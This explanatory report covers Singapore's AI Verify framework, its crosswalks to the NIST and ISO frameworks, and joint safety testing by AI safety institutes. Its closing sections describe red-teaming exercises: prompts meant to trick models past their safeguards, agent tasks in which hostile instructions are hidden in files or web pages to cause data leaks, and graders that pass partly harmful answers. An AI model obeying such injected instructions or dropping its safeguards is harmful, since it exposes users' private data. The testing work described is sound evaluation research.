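# Ong Chen Hui on matching Singapore's AI Verify with NIST and other international frameworks

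## Ong Chen Hui, AI Verify and her case for common tests

Ong Chen Hui is a computer scientist and an Assistant Chief Executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body that regulates and promotes Singapore's digital sector. She heads its Business and Technology Group (BizTech), whose engineers built AI Verify, a voluntary framework and software toolkit for testing AI systems. Since releasing AI Verify in 2022, IMDA has tried to align it with the risk guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standards of ISO, and the tests that the UK and other governments run on advanced models. The aim, which officials call interoperability, is to let companies use work done under one country's framework to meet another's expectations.

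Ong has made few recorded remarks about common tests, and they support only part of the case for them. Most of that case comes from IMDA as an agency, the AI Verify Foundation (a not-for-profit that IMDA set up in 2023 to develop AI Verify and related tools) and Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for digital policy.

### From malware to AI testing

Ong came to AI from computer security. In her biography for the Singapore University of Technology and Design, *Dr Ong Chen Hui*, she lists malware analysis and security monitoring among her earlier jobs, along with a doctorate in computer science under the Singapore-MIT Alliance. Before IMDA, she worked at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, and was regional chief technology officer of Trustwave, a security company in the Singtel group, according to her speaker page for Singapore International Cyber Week.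 She was cluster director of BizTech, which was then new, when Navarro (2021) interviewed her for *The buzz behind BizTech*. By June 2023 she was Assistant Chief Executive, and the Singapore Government Directory's undated *BizTech Group* page lists her in the same post.

The speaker page credits her with developing both AI Verify and Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for testing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. She describes her role more modestly, saying that she leads the engineering teams that develop products such as AI Verify. The programme for IMDA's *ATxAI* (2024), a conference in Singapore, lists Thomas Tay of BizTech as responsible for developing the AI Verify toolkit. IMDA's *From labs to policy* (2025) describes Project Moonshot through the work of Seok Min, whose team moved quickly once companies such as Google began asking which language model was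 right for them and how to ensure that an application was safe.

Ong also chaired the Foundation's Governing Committee in May 2024. It is unclear whether she still does. The undated speaker page lists her as chair, but the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) names Lee Wan Sie as Executive Director and mentions no chair. Under the Foundation's membership charter, representatives of its "premier" members elect the chair, who breaks ties on a committee that guides strategy and the product roadmap. In June 2023 those members were IMDA and six companies, including Google, IBM and Microsoft. The Foundation is also a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA. As chair, Ong therefore spoke for a body that her employer owned and large AI vendors helped to steer. This makes the Foundation well suited to agreeing on tests that companies will actually use, though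 less obviously suited to setting strict ones.

### What AI Verify checks

IMDA first released AI Verify in May 2022 for an international pilot, which drew interest from more than 50 companies, and opened the code to everyone in June 2023. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, a copy of IMDA's announcement, lists the framework's 11 principles: transparency, explainability, repeatability or reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being. IMDA chose principles that it thought governments had already converged on, and described them as consistent with those of the EU and the OECD.

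Every principle comes with process checks, numbered items that ask an organisation to show, with documents, that it has done something. There were more than 80 of them in late 2023, when IMDA presented the tool to the international standards committee for AI in the slides published as ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Singapore's Approach to AI Governance*. Under fairness, for instance, a company has to:

- set a strategy for choosing fairness metrics that suit the purpose of the application
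- define sensitive features in line with the law and its own corporate values
- establish a process for picking the sub-populations between which the system should produce fair outcomes

Technical tests cover only fairness, explainability and robustness. The user loads the model, a set of test data and the correct answers for that data. The toolkit then treats the model as a black box, feeding in inputs and examining the outputs. In its slides, IMDA compares this to a penetration test in cybersecurity, Ong's old field. A bank, for example, could run past applications through its loan model to see whether the model's mistakes affect one group of applicants more than another. The tests run on the company's own systems.

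At the end, the toolkit generates a report that combines the test results with the answers to the process checks, which the company can show to customers, shareholders or regulators. According to IMDA's slides, AI Verify lets organisations demonstrate their own claims, but does not define pass or fail or certify that a system has met a standard. It also does not guarantee that a tested system is free from risk or bias. An outside auditor may use the toolkit as part of its own certification. The accreditation programme that the Foundation launched in 2026 accredits testing firms, not the systems they test.

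AI Verify's design limits its use as a common test in two ways. It relies entirely on documentary evidence for eight of its 11 principles. It also lets each company choose its own fairness metrics and sensitive features, so two companies can answer the same questions honestly and still produce reports that measure different things.

The 2023 toolkit also handled only an older kind of AI, models that sort or predict from tables and images. IMDA extended the testing framework to generative AI in May 2025. It still states on its *About artificial intelligence (AI)* page that AI Verify cannot test generative AI, but that text dates from before a March 2024 consultation deadline. Project Moonshot offers hands-on tests of language models through benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) and red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave.

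### The American counterpart

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023, and it too is voluntary. It divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and lines of responsibility, and applies to the other three. Map means working out where and how people will use a system and whom it might harm. Measure means assessing those risks with tests, metrics or expert judgement, and Manage means prioritising the risks, acting on them and monitoring them afterwards. Each function has a list of outcomes, and organisations choose which to pursue. In 2024 NIST added the Generative AI Profile, a supplement with suggested actions for generative AI. The AI RMF contains no software and prescribes no particular test, so it is closer to AI Verify's process checks than to its technical tests. IMDA has worked with NIST on two crosswalks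 (tables of corresponding items in the two frameworks), released in 2023 and 2025.

### What Ong has said

Ong made her clearest statement on common tests at the end of May 2024. On 29 May, she and Peter Mattson, president of the benchmark-building consortium MLCommons, signed a memorandum of intent to develop shared safety benchmarks for generative AI, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Collaboration with MLCommons* page. In the MLCommons press release, Ong described the step as "first moves towards globally accepted AI safety benchmarks and testing standards". She said the aim was to help the Foundation's partners build trust in their models and applications across the range of cultures and languages "in which they were developed".

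Speaking for the Foundation, Ong took the position that safety tests should be globally accepted and that they are a way to build trust. She didn't mention NIST, the UK or the cost of complying with several regimes. It was Mattson, in the same release, who explicitly promised benchmarks that deal with risks across different languages, cultures and value systems.

She came closer to giving a reason that same week, at the Foundation's first anniversary. She announced that the Foundation had mapped AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and would merge AI Verify with Veritas, the toolkit of Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore. As OpenGov Asia (2024) paraphrases her, she was responding to user feedback that AI Verify needed to align with emerging standards and serve the testing needs of particular sectors. The one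 sentence that the AI Verify Foundation (2024) quotes from her talk is about a plan to involve members more in work on generative AI governance. So the best evidence for her view of alignment is a reporter's summary, though it agrees with what she announced.

In her 2021 interview with Navarro, before AI Verify was released, she spoke more about national goals. She hoped that Singapore's companies and scientists would "take the lead in developing and deploying responsible AI", and she described BizTech's task as making local enterprises more competitive. These goals are compatible with wanting global tests, because a country that promotes itself as a trusted place to do business benefits if others recognise its tests.

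Conference programmes show when Ong spoke but not what she said. IMDA's *ATxAI 2023* (2023) lists her on a panel about governing generative AI on 7 June 2023, with speakers from Google, Salesforce and the investment company Temasek. NIST's Elham Tabassi was on a different panel that day, about governance approaches around the world, with Yeong Zee Kin as the IMDA official. On 31 May 2024, Ong joined a panel on the science of AI safety with Akiko Murakami and Elizabeth Kelly, then heads of the Japanese and US AI safety institutes (state-backed bodies that test advanced AI and study how to test it). Asia Tech x Singapore's *Dr Ong Chen Hui* (2025) lists her as a moderator at the same annual event in May 2025. Press interviews in which she discusses NIST or Britain's testing work are hard to find, and there may be none.

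One likely explanation is the division of labour inside IMDA. Yeong, and then Denise Wong, ran the group in charge of data protection and AI governance, while Ong's group built the technology. The AI Verify Foundation's *Inaugural meet up 31 August 2023* (2023) fits this pattern, as Wong gave the keynote on the Foundation's broad vision and Ong followed with the roadmap and opportunities for collaboration.

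### The argument for interoperability

The full case therefore comes from several people. It starts with the problem of a company that sells an AI product in more than one country and faces different expectations in each. Teo raised this in May 2025 when she announced the second NIST crosswalk. According to the AI Verify Foundation, she said that mapping the frameworks would make it easier for companies active in both Singapore and the United States to meet their "AI safety obligations" in each country. "Obligations" is a strong word, since both frameworks are voluntary and IMDA said in 2023 that it had no current plans for general AI regulation. Pressure on a company is more likely to come from customers, investors or sector regulators.

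The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has made the cost argument for common rules most bluntly. GovInsider quotes him as warning that "a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs" and protects no one. Teo followed his remarks by citing Singapore's own effort to agree common digital rules within ASEAN, the association of 11 Southeast Asian states. Ong hasn't made the cost argument in any recorded remark, but the Veritas merger applies much the same logic within Singapore, where a bank might otherwise face one toolkit from the central bank and another from IMDA. How much a company saves when frameworks are aligned depends on what work it would otherwise repeat. A table of corresponding items can spare it from writing the same policy document twice, but not from running a second test if a foreign customer wants a different one.

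The government, rather than Ong, makes the argument from Singapore's size. Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes global standard to test generative AI systems to build trust* (2026) says the country is pushing for globally recognised standards because it is a small state that is ahead in adopting AI. The digital ministry made a related point about expertise in February 2025, when MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* argued for a consistent method of testing across languages and cultures because "no one party can accomplish that alone". A small country can't impose its rules on others, but it can try to influence shared standards by offering a draft early. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) presented AI Verify from the start as a way to shape future AI standards with global partners, and IMDA's slides of late 2023 offered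 the process checks to the ISO committee as input.

Ong and her agency, IMDA, are closest on the last point, comparability. If two laboratories test the same model with different questions and scoring, a buyer learns little from comparing their results. IMDA told the ISO committee in 2023 that the field needed standards so that evaluations would be reliable and consistent across models and applications. In April 2026 it argued, in a statement carried by TechNode Global, that a common framework builds trust by making results easier to reproduce and compare. Ong's 2024 remark also linked globally accepted benchmarks to trust, and IMDA added the point about reproducibility.

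This step seems the strongest of the four on technical grounds, but AI Verify's original design supports it least, since users choose so much of what they measure. A benchmark with fixed questions supports it better, though a test that is identical everywhere may miss harms specific to one place. IMDA's slides listed the shortage of tests for particular cultures and fields as a gap, alongside the need for standardised assessment. Their example of a remedy was an exercise with the AI company Anthropic, which supplied access to its model and a platform for red teaming, while IMDA supplied the cultural knowledge and did the probing. The two wanted to develop a shared method for finding such harms, with the content left to people who know the culture.

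## How AI Verify is mapped to the NIST and ISO frameworks

Singapore has crosswalks from AI Verify to the AI RMF (October 2023), ISO/IEC 42001 (June 2024) and the Generative AI Profile (May 2025). All three are two-column tables. They save a compliance team some searching, and in places a lot of writing, but they don't support officials' strongest claims about them.

### The October 2023 crosswalk

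The left column of the first table, NIST (2023), lists the 19 categories into which the AI RMF divides its four functions: six under Govern, five under Map, and four each under Measure and Manage. The right column lists the AI Verify items that relate to each category. A short number such as Fairness 7.2 refers to a whole section of AI Verify, and a longer one such as 7.4.2 refers to a single process. The table doesn't explain any of these matches.

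*Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*, from the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the fullest account of how the agencies made the crosswalk. When IMDA released AI Verify in 2022, NIST was organising public workgroups on its own framework, and the two agencies began working together under the Singapore–US Partnership for Growth and Innovation. The two governments announced the result on 13 October 2023 in Washington, at their first Dialogue on Critical and Emerging Technologies, which Teo co-chaired.

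The following claims come from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) and the AI Verify Foundation, not from Ong. The ministry made the strongest one. In *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023), it announced that the two countries "have made their AI Governance frameworks interoperable" and that companies would have lower compliance costs. It attributed a milder position to both governments, saying they welcomed the crosswalk as an important step in aligning international frameworks. In its *Resource Library*, the AI Verify Foundation tells companies that the crosswalk will let them use AI Verify to "achieve the desired outcomes of both" frameworks.

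NIST is more careful, warning on its *Crosswalk Documents* page that a listing does not imply endorsement of the other framework, or that "either resource comprehensively covers the contents of the other". The page also includes crosswalks from Japan, South Korea, Microsoft and others, so a listing doesn't give AI Verify special standing in the United States.

### The May 2025 crosswalk

The second NIST table is much more detailed. IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) maps individual actions suggested in the Generative AI Profile, rather than whole categories, to one or more process checks each. NIST lists itself as the provider of the 2023 table and IMDA as the provider of this one. The second table is dated 28 May 2025, a day before the release of the AI Verify edition that covers generative AI.

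The table has 212 actions, and 160 of them point to just one check. Four checks do much of the work:

| AI Verify check | Actions it answers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability 9.10.1 | 19 | Feedback from outsiders before and after release |
| Safety 4.9.1 | 16 | Ways to trace where AI-generated content came from |
| Safety 4.9.2 | 15 | Evidence that the tracing works |
| Accountability 9.5.4 | 15 | A process for managing incidents |

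The crosswalk uses 58 of the 112 checks in the 2025 edition of IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. It leaves out reproducibility, although that principle has 12 checks and appeared in 11 of the 19 rows in 2023. IMDA doesn't give a reason, and it labels ten of the 12 checks as applying to generative AI. It probably left reproducibility out because the Profile, as a supplement, has few actions about keeping versions of code and training data. Four rows also mistakenly point to fairness checks (7.6.1 and 7.7.1) that IMDA labels as applying only to traditional AI, although the table covers generative AI.

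Technical tests play little part in either NIST crosswalk. The 2023 table leaves out AI Verify's tests because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the AI RMF has no testing toolkit to map them to. The tests can still help a company use the framework. For example, NIST suggests using fairness metrics to compare how a system performs across groups, and AI Verify's software can calculate some of these metrics. The 2025 edition of AI Verify marks five checks as technical tests. The new crosswalk matches three of them to only 11 of its 212 actions, and matches the other 201 to documents alone.

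The best evidence of real alignment is in the checks themselves, because IMDA copied NIST's wording into some of them in the 2025 edition. Section 4.10, on documenting how a system was tested, repeats subcategory 2.3 of NIST's Map function almost word for word. Section 9.11, on weighing AI against alternatives that don't use it, repeats subcategory 2.1 of Manage. Sections 9.2, 9.10 and 9.12 also follow NIST's text closely. This shared wording probably helps interoperability more than the table does, because a company can reuse its answers with some confidence where both frameworks cover the same thing in the same language.

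### A chatbot on a bought-in model

Suppose a company in Singapore sells American clients a customer-service chatbot that runs on a language model bought from a vendor. The company has worked through AI Verify, and a client asks how it handles third-party risk under the AI RMF.

The company would use the 2023 crosswalk to look up GOVERN 6, the category for risks from third-party software and data. The row refers to one transparency item, Reproducibility 3.13, Safety 4.4 and 4.5, Data Governance 8.1 to 8.4 and Accountability 9.5. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a reference to a whole section means every process in it is relevant. The company therefore has to search several parts of its AI Verify file for whatever concerns the vendor. Much of the data governance material covers the source and quality of training data, which the vendor holds and the company may never see.

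With the 2025 crosswalk, it can look up a single action. GV-6.2-003 is the third action under subcategory 6.2 of Govern, and its opening words, as reproduced on the reference site myctrl.tools, are "Establish incident response plans for third-party GAI technologies" (GAI is generative AI). The crosswalk sets three checks beside it:

- Safety 4.5.2 asks for monitoring of third-party systems, a fallback plan, and contracts with "clear assignment of liability and responsibilities".
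- Security 5.3.1 asks the company to assess its AI supply chain and "ensure that suppliers adhere to policy and security standards", or to manage the risk in some other way.
- Security 5.8.1 asks for "appropriate incident response, escalation and remediation plans".

The company can reuse its incident plan, which covers the core of the NIST action, and the vendor contract, which shows who has to act when the model fails. Safety 4.5.2 repeats NIST's phrase about contingency processes for failures or incidents. But the company still has to check its plan against the action, because the evidence that IMDA lists under Security 5.8.1 concerns attacks, outages and cyber incidents. A plan written only for that security check could miss a case where the vendor updates the model and the chatbot starts giving customers wrong refund terms, since this involves no attack or outage.

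In this row, moving from the NIST action to the AI Verify checks takes more work than moving the other way. An American company that has followed only the opening of GV-6.2-003 has an incident plan, but it still needs the contract terms, the monitoring and the supply-chain assessment to complete the three AI Verify checks.

Safety 4.5.2 also appears beside all seven actions under subcategory 6.2, which include recording past incidents and looking for over-reliance on a vendor. AI Verify gives each check one set of boxes (yes, no or not applicable) and a space for details. The American client can't tell from a "yes" at 4.5.2 which of the seven actions the company has taken.

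Some of the checks that matter most to this company are missing from the 2025 table. Under Reproducibility 3.12.1, a company runs its own test set on a third-party model to check the vendor's accuracy claims. Under Accountability 9.9.1, it considers whether it needs the third-party model at all, and under 9.9.2, what it knows about the model's training and weak points. An American company that used the crosswalk as its guide to AI Verify would skip all three checks.

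### Does meeting one framework meet the other?

The Foundation's claim that AI Verify can achieve the outcomes of both frameworks is true in a weak sense. Neither framework sets a pass mark, so a company largely decides for itself when it has achieved an outcome. Even for red teaming, AI Verify has the company's own product and risk staff judge whether the scores are acceptable.

A row in the mapping shows that two items deal with related subjects, not that they are equally strict. The clearest case is MEASURE 2, the 2023 category for evaluating whether systems are trustworthy, which is matched to items under all 11 AI Verify principles. That is reasonable because trustworthiness covers all of them, but it hardly helps readers find the most relevant items. The 2025 table improves on this by splitting MEASURE 2 into 49 actions.

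The Future of Privacy Forum acknowledges that the mapping is not one-to-one. Accountability 9.1.1, for example, appears under both GOVERN 4 and GOVERN 5. It attributes this to the documents' different purposes, since NIST's framework is for managing risk and AI Verify is for testing systems and the practices around them. It still concludes that the crosswalk's practical relevance to organisations active in both countries "cannot be overstated". It also describes interoperability as the "cross-border interchangeable use of frameworks", although the chatbot example doesn't support calling them interchangeable.

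The argument that the crosswalk lowers costs is stronger. A company can use it to see where its existing vendor contract, incident plan and acceptable-use policy might fit, which is a saving even if every row is approximate. The size of that saving is unclear. Singapore's 2023 announcement included no figure, and the AI Verify Foundation was still inviting companies to try the approach and share their experience.

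The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2025) is a more informative table, which maps the same Profile to a general catalogue of security controls. For the first Govern subcategory, it records that the two items "intersect" and gives the link a strength of 5. The Secure Controls Framework bases its 2026 version on NIST's own mapping method, NIST IR 8477. If IMDA added columns for the type and strength of each link to its own crosswalk, the chatbot company could quickly see which rows need more work.

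Some references in the 2023 crosswalk don't match the 2025 edition of AI Verify. The crosswalk cites Reproducibility 3.13 and 3.14, but in the 2025 edition that section ends at 3.12. It also cites a section 12, "Organisational Considerations", which no longer exists. Accountability 9.5 is the most misleading reference because the number still exists. The 2023 crosswalk cites it in all three rows about third parties, but in the 2025 edition 9.5 covers a company's internal governance, and the questions about bought-in models are in 9.9. Current versions also differ from each other. The online checklist on the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page has four data governance checks, while the 2025 crosswalk cites six.

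Neither NIST crosswalk gives a company any legal protection. IMDA states that its framework is not an authoritative statement of the law, and NIST does not endorse the frameworks it lists, so the 2023 table is not American approval of AI Verify. A regulator or customer in either country can accept the other framework's paperwork, but the tables do not require them to.

### The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001

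Unlike AI Verify and the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 offers certification. An outside body audits how an organisation manages its AI and can issue a certificate. The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk, which Ong announced in 2024, is therefore the only one of the three that links AI Verify to a standard companies can be certified against.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) covers only part of the standard, though. It maps to the control objectives in Annex A, with rows on subjects such as AI policy, impact assessment, data and suppliers. FSI-AgentGov, a set of AI controls for financial firms, distinguishes these objectives from clauses 4 to 10, which contain the certifiable requirements for the management system. The *Crosswalk* has no rows for the clauses on leadership, internal audit or management review. Microsoft's map from the AI RMF to the same standard, which NIST hosts, does include those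 clauses.

In the performance section of its *ISO 42001 Interactive Compliance Checklist*, the certification company LRQA asks whether an organisation monitors its AI management system, audits it at planned intervals and has management review it. An organisation could answer yes to all three questions even if its chatbot performed poorly.

A test method specifies what to feed into a system, what to measure and how to score the result. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control that requires organisations to have a process for verifying and validating AI systems, but it doesn't specify how to run the tests. The proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8 is meant to cover how to test generative AI. AI Verify has some material on both process and testing, which makes it a sensible companion to ISO/IEC 42001. A company can use AI Verify's tests as evidence that it carries out the verification ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

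The AI Verify Foundation says that companies can use the toolkit to "practically demonstrate alignment" with the standard "without onerous cost". "Alignment" is the right word, since a completed AI Verify report is not a certificate and leaves much of the audit to do. This crosswalk is also partly out of date. Its rows on AI policy, resources and the use of AI systems refer only to the old section 12, so they have no match in the 2025 edition.

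The maps can also be roughly checked against each other by going from NIST to AI Verify through ISO. Microsoft links both parts of GOVERN 6 to the ISO controls on suppliers and on allocating responsibilities, and the Foundation links those controls to Accountability 9.6.1 to 9.8.1. If the chatbot company followed these links, it would reach none of the AI Verify items that the 2023 crosswalk gives for GOVERN 6. Renumbering may explain part of the mismatch. The rest is probably judgement, since people who match broad categories by subject can reasonably choose different items.

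### The pending revision of the AI RMF

NIST is also revising the AI RMF. In July 2025 the White House told NIST, in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from the framework. Slides from NIST (2026) list the revision among its tasks in March 2026, and a notice on the online edition of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) reads "A revised version is in progress." NIST doesn't appear to have published the new version yet, so the crosswalks still match the published American text.

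The row in the 2023 crosswalk most exposed to changes by NIST is GOVERN 3, on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. It is mapped to items under eight AI Verify principles. If NIST deletes or rewrites the category, those items will stay in AI Verify but lose their counterpart in GOVERN 3. The effect on the 2025 crosswalk is harder to predict because the instruction names the AI RMF and not the Profile. Four of the Profile's actions fall under the AI RMF's subcategory on environmental impact, and IMDA maps all four to a single check on benefits to the environment. NIST could remove every mention of climate change and still keep that subcategory, since energy and water use are separate subjects.

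The wording may also change, because a White House order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions remain unchanged for now. Most of the rows should still apply after a revision of this kind, because incident plans, supplier checks and security have little to do with the deleted subjects. But the crosswalks refer to NIST's items by number, so IMDA would have to go through the tables again after even a light renumbering.

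## Joint testing with the UK and other AI safety institutes

A crosswalk compares two documents, so it can't show whether people who follow them would get the same result from the same AI system. In joint testing, several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare their scores, which reveals differences in their methods. In autumn 2024, for example, Singapore, the UK and the US gave one model the same school maths problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9% and the American score was 96.4% because the institutes ran the test differently.

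### Singapore's institute and Ong's group

Singapore designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. The centre has run since October 2022 on a $50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, the centre and IMDA drive the technical work together. As the institute's "overall government agency", IMDA also develops baseline policy and deals with other governments and their institutes.

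The institute's own description doesn't mention Ong or BizTech. The full reports on the later exercises both list Lee Wan Sie, the AI Verify Foundation's Executive Director, as a contributor, but not Ong. Ong's main link to the joint tests is Project Moonshot, which her speaker page credits to her. Singapore used it to run its share of the tests.

### The UK–Singapore memorandum

Teo and Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, signed a Memorandum of Cooperation on AI safety in London on 6 November 2024. MDDI's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) lists four areas of work:

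- research on safer AI systems and on managing risk
- international safety standards and protocols, possibly through the Network, the group of AI safety institutes that launched two weeks later
- exchange of information between the two institutes
- joint development of frameworks for testing AI throughout its lifecycle

The British announcement had a more commercial emphasis. The UK government's *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade* presented the agreement alongside a forecast that the British market for AI assurance would grow six-fold by 2035.

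MDDI mentions no deadlines and no duty to test any particular model, accept the other country's results or spend money. It also doesn't say whether the memorandum is legally binding. An earlier memorandum between the two countries on cyber security, which the UK government published, expressly creates no legal obligations, and this one probably doesn't either.

It is hard to trace any later project to the memorandum. The two institutes began testing together in October 2024, before the ministers signed it. The 2025 exercise on AI agents, in which Singapore and the UK each led a strand, fits the fourth area best, but its report presents it as the Network's work. Singapore AISI describes separate bilateral projects with Japan, Canada and South Korea, but none with the UK. The memorandum seems to have formalised an existing working relationship.

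The European Commission and MDDI signed a similar administrative arrangement that month, as Connected Automated Driving's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024) reports. The arrangement covers joint testing, benchmarks, standardisation and exchanges of information on general-purpose AI models between the EU's AI Office and Singapore's institute.

### The 2024 pilot

The Network launched in San Francisco on 20 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, with the US as its first chair. Its mission statement, which NIST published in its fact sheet on the launch, includes the aim of "interoperable principles and best practices". The Network has since published three joint exercises, the last in two strands.

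| Exercise | Led by | Models | Languages | Test items | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | English; 14 languages in one benchmark | Not stated | Comparison with known answers |
| Multilingual, 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | 699 prompts in English, over 6,000 translated | One AI grader, with human checks |
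| Agents: data leaks and fraud, 2025 | Singapore | Two, unnamed | 9 | 156 tasks per language | Two AI graders and human annotators |
| Agents: cybersecurity, 2025 | UK | Two, unnamed | Not a variable | 119 tasks, ten attempts each | Whether the agent solved the task |

For the pilot, the lead institutes chose public benchmarks they knew were probably too easy for a strong model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that they wanted to learn how to run a test together and weren't looking for new findings about Llama.

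On the maths benchmark, GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight. When the scores were more than five points apart, the teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how much the model could write. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. If Singapore and the US had each tested a different model, the original gap would have looked like a real difference in ability.

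The institutes chose to prompt the model differently on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text can't answer. The US team wrote prescriptive instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving the prompt. Its F1 score was 82.7 (F1 combines precision and recall). Singapore used basic instructions with four examples and got 77.5, while the UK used basic instructions with no examples and got 73.3. All three scores are valid, but the US score is closer to what the model can do with careful prompting, while the UK score is closer to what it does with little help. Because the prompts differed in several ways, the scores don't show which difference mattered most.

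Only the US ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the US testers had given it worked examples in English for every language, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. Members concluded that they needed native speakers, and included them in the next exercise.

### Testing safeguards in ten languages

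MDDI released the first report on the multilingual exercise at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The fullest account, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), describes Singapore as the leader, while the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Japan and the UK as leaders alongside Singapore. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and each institute annotated the answers in one to three of them.

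The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick a model into dropping its safeguards. Of the 699 English prompts, 400 came from AILuminate, a benchmark by MLCommons, Ong's partner in the 2024 memorandum of intent. Using AILuminate is the closest the joint tests have come to the shared benchmarks she called for.

An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm. Averaged across languages, human annotators accepted 85.1% of answers from one model and 73.7% from the other, but the report doesn't specify which was which. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results. Safeguards against attempts to trick the models were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time.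 On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

The automated grader, a third language model, was less reliable than these averages might suggest. It disagreed with human annotators on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). Most often, the tested model opened with a warning but then helped anyway, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The grader approved the reply as factual and suitably cautious, but the human annotator thought its tone and detail encouraged the act.

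For Japanese, the grader's disagreement with people was larger than the typical gap between English and other languages. An institute that relied on the grader alone could therefore have missed the gap it was looking for. That is a good reason to base the published rates on human labels, as Vij and colleagues did. The human labels had weaknesses too, since some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again and most languages had few reviewers.

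Machine translation into Cantonese kept drifting into Mandarin, so Canada's team had to correct it heavily. The team wrote the prompts for Hong Kong readers but judged the answers by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts about misuse stopped making sense. Canada translated only 148 prompts, so the Cantonese results cover less than the full sets. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting names, places and references to each culture instead of translating literally, but they note that even rewritten prompts are hard to make equivalent. Better local tests may therefore be less comparable.

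### Testing agents

The Network published its exercise on agents in July 2025, at a meeting in Vancouver. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a strand on data leaks and fraud, led by Singapore, and one on cybersecurity, led by the UK. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also lists Japan among the leaders.

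In Singapore's strand, some tasks were outright requests for the agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page contained a hostile instruction, or the agent could easily send private data to the wrong person. The tools were simulated, so no real data could leak. The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%, with wide variation between languages. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of the larger model's results.

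These rates are much lower than in the multilingual exercise, which Seah and colleagues cautiously read as a sign that agents are harder to make safe. But the two sets of figures measure different things. An agent could fail by doing harm, by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by not managing to use its tools. In English, agents failed to complete about 30% of the benign tasks. A pass rate of 46% therefore doesn't mean that the agent behaved dangerously in the other 54% of cases, and the researchers suggest reporting each type of task separately.

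Automated graders did worse here too. One disagreed with human annotators on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. They were usually more lenient than people. For instance, when an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for going along with the request, while some graders passed it because it hadn't finished. In Mandarin, however, both graders were stricter than the annotators, so a single correction for leniency would not work in every language.

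Singapore's team applied some lessons from the previous round by using two graders instead of one and keeping their verdicts off the main annotation sheet, so that they wouldn't influence the human annotators. But translation became harder because the institutes now also had to translate parts of the tools' code. If someone changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail, and the agent's score might fall for a reason unrelated to safety. The samples were also small. With 156 tasks per language, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

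The UK's strand gives the best evidence on which settings change scores. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on practice security puzzles from two benchmarks, changing one setting at a time:

- Higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, lowered one model's success rate but not the other's.
- Extra instructions in the prompt made no significant difference, and neither did removing one of the agent's tools.
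- Allowing more text helped only up to a point. One model hit its limit on about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder benchmark, yet doubling the limit barely improved its results.
- Repeated attempts made the results more certain up to about the fifth, with little gain after that.

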